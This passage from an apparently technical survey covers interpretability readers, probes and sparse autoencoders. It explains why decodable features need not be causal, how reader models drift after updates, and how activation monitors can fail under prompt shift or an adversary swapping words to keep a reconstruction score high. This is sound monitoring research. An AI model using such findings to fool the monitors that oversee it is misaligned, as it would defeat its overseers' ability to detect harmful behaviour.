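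The probe's direction hardly ever became causal in these results, although according to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal. Xun's two preregistered hypotheses, about how the timing depends on model size and training, were both indeterminate, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models counted as weak under the study's own rules.

The early readability is also less impressive than it looks, because the grid starts at step 1,000 and has no untrained model for comparison. A word-order probe by He and colleagues scored 0.928 on Pythia-6.9B before any training, so Xun's probes may have relied largely on the wording of the prompts. Another study of the Pythia models, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), tested whether a probe could recover a binding made in the prompt, such as which value goes with which name. The probe's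 accuracy rose during training in models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters but stayed flat, at or below the baseline, in the two smallest.

Failure to steer doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept, either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best steers it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, but improved steering by a median of 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model. An ordinary probe evidently gives weight to directions that help it predict but have little effect on the model, which plausibly explains many of Xun's null results.

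### Changing the features

The direct test is to change the features and check whether the target model's behaviour changes as the reader predicts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early version of this test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much worse the model performed.

1. Choose a set *S* of features to remove, before looking at the result.
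2. Subtract their contributions from the activations, *h*′ = *h* − Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *d*ᵢ its direction. Leave everything else alone, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.
3. Run the encoder on *h*′ and give the new readout to the reader, which predicts the behaviour.
4. Let the target model continue from *h*′ and record what it does.
5. Repeat this over many prompts, with random features of similar strength as a control.

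The four-feature reader introduced at the start predicted a 97 per cent chance that the model would refuse the request for steps to build a bomb. The values in the last column below are invented, and the example assumes that removing one feature does not change the strengths of the others.

| Feature removed | Reader's prediction | Target model's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| Instructions | 91% | 90% |
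| Legal liability | 88% | 97% |
| Explosives | 21% | 25% |

The reader is about right on explosives and instructions. It is wrong on legal liability, which predicts refusals without affecting them.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False", and used an existing linear probe to predict truth from its activations. They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. They then removed equal-sized sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

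| Features removed | Main test | Average of five resamples | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. Removing the features that were only on the probe's list changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. Part of the gap in the table arises because the team chose the shared features for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap is also much smaller on held-out statements than the headline figure of 27 per cent suggests.

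Ranking a linear reader's features by the probe's weights ignores how active they are, and a feature with a large weight contributes little if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account in selecting features, removing those features changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the features that best matched the weights.

A removal that changes nothing is weaker evidence than one that changes a lot, because other features may carry the same information. This apparently happened when Munigety removed the name features from GPT-2 small. Large edits, however, can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. The reader has never trained on such states, so its prediction may fail there even if it is accurate on ordinary prompts.

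### Whether effects add up

A linear reader assumes that each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever the others are doing. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well that assumption describes the target model. For each prompt they took the 16 strongest features, kept some and removed the rest, and measured a behaviour such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its subject. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible subsets, of which they sampled 384. They fitted an additive formula to 256 of these,

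*g*(*S*) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ for every feature *i* in *S*

where *g*(*S*) is the behaviour with only the features in *S* kept, and tested it on the other 128. Their measure of failure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variance in *g* that the best formula of this kind leaves unexplained.

Across three models and six behaviours, the additive formula ranked the unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised this to 0.996. The additive formula also worked better with the learned features than with arbitrary directions covering the same part of the activations. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 2 per cent with the learned features and 12 per cent with the arbitrary directions.

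Steering was much less additive. The team added combinations of 16 published steering features to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its overall response to 1,400 exam questions. Predictions from single-feature effects had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the measured responses and left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained. Including pairwise effects raised the correlation to 0.779 and reduced the unexplained share to 39 per cent. Researchers who steer with several features at once should therefore test the combination itself.

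Even the good results don't fully support a linear reader. Ma and colleagues used hundreds of edits to fit a separate formula to each prompt, whereas a reader has to use the same weights on every prompt. Their fitted effects are also averages over many combinations, so the effect measured by removing one feature alone could be different.

### Private codes and leaking concepts

Even if the intervention test succeeds and the target model uses the features, their labels may mislead a person. An encoder and a reader trained together can develop a private code, like the odd and even strengths of the cooking feature described earlier.

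Concept bottleneck models tie each component of a representation to a named concept, but a component can also encode other information about the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) explains why. Training requires a large mutual information *I*(*Z*ⱼ;*C*ⱼ) between component *Z*ⱼ and its concept *C*ⱼ, but it doesn't limit what else *Z*ⱼ encodes. In the worst case, *Z*ⱼ could encode the whole input.

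For instance, strengths of 5 and 6 might both mean that a prompt mentions explosives, while the difference between them shows whether the prompt is fiction. Reducing the strength from 6 to 5 would then be a misleading intervention, because it would change the information about fiction but not the information about explosives.

The proposed fix also minimises *I*(*Z*ⱼ;*X*|*C*ⱼ), the information the component carries about the input *X* beyond its concept. In practice, for a yes-or-no concept, a penalty pulls the component towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and the encoder adds random noise that hides small differences. If the named concepts don't fully determine the behaviour, removing this extra information should lower the reader's score. The drop roughly measures how much of the score came from information outside the labels.

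A researcher with a finished encoder and reader could run a similar test without retraining. A person or another language model would judge which labelled concepts apply to each prompt, assign typical strengths to those features, and pass this reconstructed readout to the reader. If the reader remains accurate, the labels convey most of what it needs. A sharp drop in accuracy would mean that either the labels are inaccurate or the reader depends on something they don't describe. Training a second reader on the original features would be a poor substitute because it could learn the same code.

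### True gist, false details

Written descriptions seem safer because words already have public meanings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on natural language autoencoders, whose training rewards a description only if the reconstructor can recover the activations from it. The first experiment used a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and ordinary web text. Its descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

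Dingeto then changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives. The score should have fallen whenever the reconstruction depended on the claim, but it fell noticeably for only about 2 per cent of them. The true share is probably higher, since a check with topics known to be in the activations detected only 28 per cent of them. The score evidently depended on the descriptions' general meaning, because paraphrasing them preserved 89 per cent of the score, while masking their content words left 4 per cent. A probe also recovered few of the specific facts from the activations, which suggests that the activations had mostly lost them.

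The second experiment revealed private codes. Dingeto trained small models on stories with a fixed template, so that the truth of every claim was known, and then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. The description of one story, about Mia, a forest and a compass, scored 0.94 but got most of the details wrong.

| Claim in the description | Truth | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
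| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| at the market | forest | 0.10 |
| carrying a mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| goes on to paint | juggles, but later in the story | 0.14 |

The reconstructor depended more on the false words than on the true name. "Paint" is the clearest case, because the activations came from a point before the story mentioned any activity for the word to describe. Codes of this kind appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

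The encoder and reader in a Predictive Concept Decoder could also develop a code, because Huang and colleagues train them together on web text. Freezing the encoder afterwards would preserve any such code. Dingeto's experiments covered only readers that reconstruct activations, so they don't show that Predictive Concept Decoders developed one.

### Training the target model instead

Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction didn't increase the share of such claims. The verbalizer raised its reward by merging and rearranging sentences. Training the target model to produce activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased information that probes could previously recover.

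Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model in a different way. It adds small linear predictors that must recover chosen content from the activations during training, and minimises

*L* = *L*_LM + *w* *L*_heads

where *L*_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, *L*_heads is the loss of the added predictors and *w* sets their weight. In the story models, newly trained probes then recovered all the chosen content, new verbalizers stated it correctly nearly every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

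RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a model pretrained on real text. With 64 chosen words, the performance loss was 0.010 nats, which was indistinguishable from zero, and new probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, up from 0.77–0.80. With 512 words, the performance loss rose to 0.14–0.20 nats. The words stated by a new verbalizer were true only 44 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent without RECAP, and many of the false words still affected the reconstruction.

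When Dingeto continued training without the added predictors, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

A more basic drawback for anyone measuring an existing model is that RECAP can't be added to frozen weights, so it produces a different model. RECAP also makes information easier to read without making the model use it. When Dingeto replaced activations at the layer in question, the model's behaviour barely changed.

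### When prediction is enough

Monitoring is the strongest case for relying on prediction alone. A monitor that stops a conversation before a harmful reply only has to trigger at the right time; it doesn't have to steer the model or explain it. A feature that accompanies the behaviour can work as well for this as one that causes it. Xun makes this argument for probes, which can be excellent for detection even when they are useless for control.

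Xun's data support this conclusion less firmly than the paper claims. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers distinguished the two labels barely better than chance (AUROC 0.524), while the probe distinguished them almost perfectly. The probe detected the correct label but would have predicted the model's answers poorly, so a monitor needs labels taken from the model's behaviour.

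Even with the right labels, the argument holds only while the prompts in use resemble those in the test. Suppose a law firm adopts the model from the first example. Of the firm's next 100 prompts, 10 are harmful and 90 are harmless, and the target model still refuses only the harmful ones. The legal feature is active on 9 of the harmful prompts but also on 70 of the harmless ones, because lawyers' prompts are often about the law. The reader's accuracy falls from 90 to 29 per cent, even though the target model has not changed.

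*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots from images and instructions, proposes a way to catch such failures early. It calls a signal weakly decodable if a probe works on new data from the training distribution, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone deliberately changes the inputs that determine the right answer. For example, if a red mug was the only target in training, a probe might learn to track the mug's position whatever the robot is supposed to pick up. That probe would work on new data where the mug was still the target, but fail if the target changed.

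For refusals, a researcher could add legal language to harmless prompts and remove it from harmful ones, rerun the target model to get new labels, and score the old reader against them. Intervention tests are also useful here, even for someone who only wants a monitor. If the danger feature does cause the target model's refusals, a reader of that feature should stay accurate on the law firm's prompts. Later training of the target model can still make the reader inaccurate, because the same information may move to different directions in the activations.

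People may also cause a shift on purpose. Dingeto simulated an adversary who replaced a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the false word that best preserved the reconstruction score. The score barely fell, so it was useless as a warning of the change. A separate probe on the activations distinguished true from false words on the RECAP model (AUROC 0.95), but did no better than chance on the ordinary model. The protection covered only the words chosen in training, and Dingeto did not test attacks that alter the activations themselves.

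## What a low reader score shows

Suppose a new reader of refusals has a held-out loss of 0.96 bits, while always predicting the 40 per cent refusal rate would give 0.97. This small improvement has at least five possible explanations, so it doesn't show that the target model's activations contain no information about refusal. The table lists the explanations in the order to check them.

| Step | Check | Result | Explanation |
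|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the target model many times on each prompt | Replies vary so much that no reader could do much better | The behaviour is random |
| 2 | Score the reader on the version of the target model it learned from | The score is good there | The reader no longer matches the target model |
| 3 | Inspect the training loss, then plant a known signal in the readout | The loss never fell, or the reader misses the signal | The reader is too weak or badly trained |
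| 4 | Train the same kind of reader on the full activations | The score is much better | The readout discarded the information |
| 5 | Repeat step 4 at other layers and tokens | The score is good elsewhere | The activations lack the information at the original point |

Repeat runs come first because they don't need a reader. If the target model's choice has an average entropy of 0.30 bits, as in the earlier example, a better reader could in principle recover another 0.66 bits. If the entropy is 0.95 bits, almost nothing is left to recover. Step 2 matters only if the target model has changed since the reader was trained.

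Step 3 has to come before any comparison of inputs, because a faulty reader would also do badly with the full activations, making it look as if they lacked the information. The full activations also have thousands of entries, which a reader can easily overfit, so the reader trained on them needs its own planted signal. A good score at step 4 could also mean that the readout kept the information in a form the first reader couldn't use, like the exclusive-or pattern for a linear reader. Trying a more flexible reader on the readout can reveal this.

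Step 5 can't show that the information is absent from the target model's activations. The model computes its reply from its activations over the prompt, so together they determine how likely it is to refuse. If the behaviour isn't random and readers fail at every layer and token, either the readers are inadequate or the information is spread across activations that no single reader received together.

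The invented stories of Dingeto include clear cases of the last two explanations. In Mia's story, the activations couldn't contain the activity because the story had not yet mentioned it. In a second set of stories, about a marketplace, the activations contained information that the written descriptions failed to convey. Probes recovered certain details from the activations 55 to 72 per cent of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time.

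### Planting a known signal

A positive control is a test in which the researcher knows there is something to find. For a reader model, the researcher adds a signal about the behaviour to the readout, retrains the reader with the same settings, and reduces the signal until the reader fails to detect it.

The simplest signal is an extra on/off feature that matches the refusal label on a chosen share of prompts, so we can state the dose in bits. The values in the last column below are invented.

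| Prompts on which the feature matches the label | Information planted (bits) | Extra information recovered (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

This reader would probably have found a natural feature worth 0.11 bits but could have missed one worth 0.03.

A signal planted in the readout tests only the reader. A signal planted in the activations, before the encoder runs, also tests the encoder. If the reader finds the signal in the readout but misses the one planted in the activations, the encoder discarded the latter, perhaps because it was too weak to be among the 16 strongest features.

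The researcher also needs a detection threshold based on what the whole procedure produces when there is nothing to find. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) runs its entire pipeline on random noise, because cross-validation made chance scores vary more than the theory predicted. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) shuffles the labels and refits each probe 200 times. As a different kind of positive control, it also checks that the pipeline gives a high score to a model fine-tuned to show the effect under study.

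A test that avoids false alarms can still miss real signals. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied whether certain internal signals of image classifiers help predict their mistakes, beyond what their output confidence already reveals. Even with artificial labels generated from the confidence alone, so that the internal signals could add nothing, a small neural network showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests. This happened because training kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, while the tests compared log-loss. Choosing the version by log-loss removed the false alarms, but the corrected test missed a planted signal of about 0.005 nats (0.007 bits) in all 20 runs in each of two settings. A different test, which compared the real signals with plausible substitutes, detected it in 11 runs in one setting and 10 in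 the other.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used planted signals to measure how strong a signal its negative result could rule out. Detection became reliable only at a dose of 0.710 on the paper's scale, while the observed level was 0.092. A real signal several times stronger than the observed one could therefore have been missed.

### Next candidate or final answer

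Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that when a probe recovers a language model's final answer partway through its written reasoning, it may be detecting only the next word rather than a decision. The reasoning usually names several candidate answers, and just before each name, the activations must contain whatever the model needs to write it. The paper calls this an imminent-emission signal.

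They separated the two signals with DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role. They took the activations just before the model first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one and went on to answer correctly. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. Each probe gives candidate *k* the score

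*s*ₖ = (*Ux*)·(*Va*ₖ)

where *x* is the normalised activation vector, *a*ₖ is the target model's vector for the candidate, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe has 20,480 parameters.

The two predictions have different chance levels. With *K* candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/*K* of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one, so a probe that learns only to avoid the right answer scores 1/(*K* − 1). Han and colleagues used these as their nulls, and counted a signal as readable only if

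(accuracy − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*) ≥ 3

where *p*₀ is the average chance level and *n* the number of test cases. The next candidate also had to be at least 15 points above chance. For the final answer on the 353 Qwen puzzles, the threshold comes to about 24.8 per cent.

| Target model and task | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
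| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, public logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 points |

The final answer was below the threshold in all three rows. The public puzzles provide weaker evidence, because only 61 had a wrong candidate before the right one, and the team had to include positions after the model had named the answer. Elsewhere in the Qwen DecisionDepth replies, the final answer was readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18.2 per cent at 16 tokens before that point, 39.3 per cent at four tokens and 85.7 per cent at one token.

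The team tested whether the probe could have detected a final-answer signal by adding the correct answer's vector to the activations at three strengths and retraining the probe.

| Dose | Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DecisionDepth | Qwen3.5-4B, public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 97.5% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% | not reported |
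| None | 22.1% | 24.0% | 16.6% |

The probe detected one tenth of the full dose in both models on DecisionDepth but missed it on the public puzzles, so the low score on the puzzles rules out only a much stronger signal. For Llama, accuracy was lower with the smallest dose than with none. This is probably random variation, especially as the zero-dose figure is the median of three training runs and the others each come from one.

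To test whether a larger reader would do better, the team also trained four readers, ranging from a very simple scorer to a network with 6.3 million parameters. Training accuracy rose with capacity from 30.0 to 95.9 per cent. Held-out accuracy stayed between 15.7 and 19.3 per cent at all 24 combinations of reader and training checkpoint, near the chance rate of 17.6 per cent and below the detection threshold of 22.6 per cent. These readers received activations from before the reasoning began, so the test doesn't show whether a larger reader would have found the final answer at the positions used in the main experiment.

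In another test, the team looked for the final answer in activations at the end of prompts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The first version used vectors for the text of the options, but the probe missed the planted signal, so the team discarded it as uninformative. They then gave each option position a fixed code. The new probe recovered the planted code 100 per cent of the time at full dose and 88.2 per cent at one tenth. The team looked at the unaltered activations only after this check, and there the probe was right 26.6 per cent of the time, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

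The main result doesn't hold in every setting. With Qwen3-8B, MMLU questions and a reader that could use all the preceding text, both signals were readable and the final answer was the stronger. At one layer, the reader's accuracy was 62.8 points above the baseline for the final answer and 23.0 points above it for the next candidate. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the reader predicted the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 per cent, so it was predicting the model's behaviour rather than the truth. The model, task, positions and reader all differed from the main experiment, and nobody has established which of these differences reversed the result.

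The team tried to find out by running the new reader on DecisionDepth, but the reader's training failed. In one diagnostic on Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes for the next candidate reduced their training loss. On Qwen3-8B, these probes ended with losses of 1.80 to 1.91, no better than the 1.79 that uniform guessing gave on the Qwen3.5-4B puzzles. The team therefore didn't calculate any accuracies, which was the right decision. The simpler probe had predicted the next candidate with 96.6 per cent accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B, so a low score from the new reader would have been misleading.

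### Readers that no longer match the model

In an appendix to *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto tested readers on models that continued to train. The readers' performance dropped almost to chance within 1,500 further steps in all three runs. Readers also failed completely on models trained from a different random seed.

The repair needs no behaviour labels. Dingeto ran the original and changed models on the same text and collected about 7,000 pairs of activation vectors. These were enough to fit an affine map, a matrix *A* and a shift *b* chosen so that

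*A* *h*_new + *b* ≈ *h*_old

With activations converted this way, the old readers regained their original performance in all nine cases. The activations had changed in a fairly complicated way. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also needed other linear changes, such as stretching, in 16 to 64 dimensions.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found the same kind of drift in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes to detect properties such as personal information in a prompt, then updated the models. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, rarely reduced the probes' performance much. Fine-tuning lowered their AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probes on the new activations recovered a median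 of 98 per cent of the lost performance.

In a separate test, an affine map repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or reached an AUROC of 0.70. But the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned to about their original level (0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally).

A fall in a frozen reader's score is therefore weak evidence that information has disappeared, and a newly trained reader provides a better test. When Dingeto removed RECAP's predictors from Pythia-160M, even new probes' accuracy at identifying one of 64 words fell from 99.1 to 32.0 per cent in 250 steps. No affine map could have restored a linear reader's accuracy, because the map and reader together would form another linear reader, which the new probe could have learned.

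A reader model's labels may change when the target model changes, unlike Duan's labels, which describe the prompts. For example, if further training teaches the target to refuse questions about the law, a realigned reader would still detect that a question was about the law, but would wrongly predict that the target would comply. Researchers therefore need new labels, and should compare the realigned reader with a new reader.

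| Realigned old reader | New reader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The activations changed, but the old relationship to behaviour still holds |
| Poor | Good | The relationship between features and behaviour changed, or the map was inadequate |
| Poor | Poor | The information is gone or harder to extract |

With a compact readout, the map has to be applied before the encoder, which was also trained on the old activations.

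### An audit of written readouts

In an August 2026 blog post, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Jai Sood tested whether written descriptions of a model's activations reveal that pressure changed its answer. The post is one researcher's unreviewed work, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implemented and ran the experiments.

Sood audited two released natural language autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. In the main experiments, the model answered opinion questions with and without pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. A trial counted as swayed if the answer changed to the option the prompt favoured. The autoencoder described the activations at the last token of the pressured prompt, and Sood tested whether a word-count classifier could identify swayed trials from the description. The table gives AUROC scores,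 where 0.5 is chance.

| Input | Pressure from one person's stated opinion | Pressure from a claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Written description | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| One dimension of the activations | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| Activations, linear probe | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The descriptions were no more useful than the answer alone. Probes on the activations did better, by a wide margin for the claimed majority, so the activations contained some of the information. The classifier could identify the model's answer from the descriptions with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so both the classifier and the descriptions worked for that task.

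The low score could still be due to the reader's limitations. The classifier only counts words, and a better reader might have found clues it missed. Sood also tried a language-model judge, which was given one description from a swayed trial and one from an unswayed trial and had to pick which came from the swayed trial. As a positive control, Sood planted a unique word in every description from a swayed trial. The judge was right only 43.0 per cent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 per cent for Gemma, when guessing would give 50 per cent, so Sood didn't use it in the other experiments.

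The gap also depended on the data. On another dataset, with only 32 distinct claims, the descriptions scored between 0.829 and 0.920, and the probe's advantage was less than 0.1. For the claimed majority with Qwen, the question text alone scored 0.614, higher than the description.

Sood suggests that the autoencoder's training never rewarded it for reporting whether pressure worked. Adding a true sentence about whether it did to a description helped the reconstruction no more than adding a false one. This result only weakly supports Sood's explanation, because Dingeto found that reconstructions can be insensitive even to information known to be in the activations.

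### An upper limit

A well-controlled low score supports an upper limit on the strength of signals of the planted kind, for the readers and positions tested and after allowing for sampling error. On Qwen's 353 DecisionDepth puzzles, the final-answer probe was 22.1 per cent accurate, with a 95 per cent margin of about 4.3 points, so its true accuracy could be as high as 26.4 per cent. The probe reached 31.7 per cent with one tenth of the planted dose and 24.9 per cent with the smallest dose. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a signal as strong as the one-tenth dose, but it can't exclude one as weak as the smallest.

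Even this limit covers only signals that resemble the planted vector. The target model might represent its final answer in a different direction, or in a combination of features that the probe can't compute. For refusals, a researcher could plant one signal in a single feature, spread another thinly over many features, and encode a third in a combination of two features. If the reader found all three, the limit would cover more kinds of signal, but a low score still wouldn't prove that the readout contains no information about refusal.
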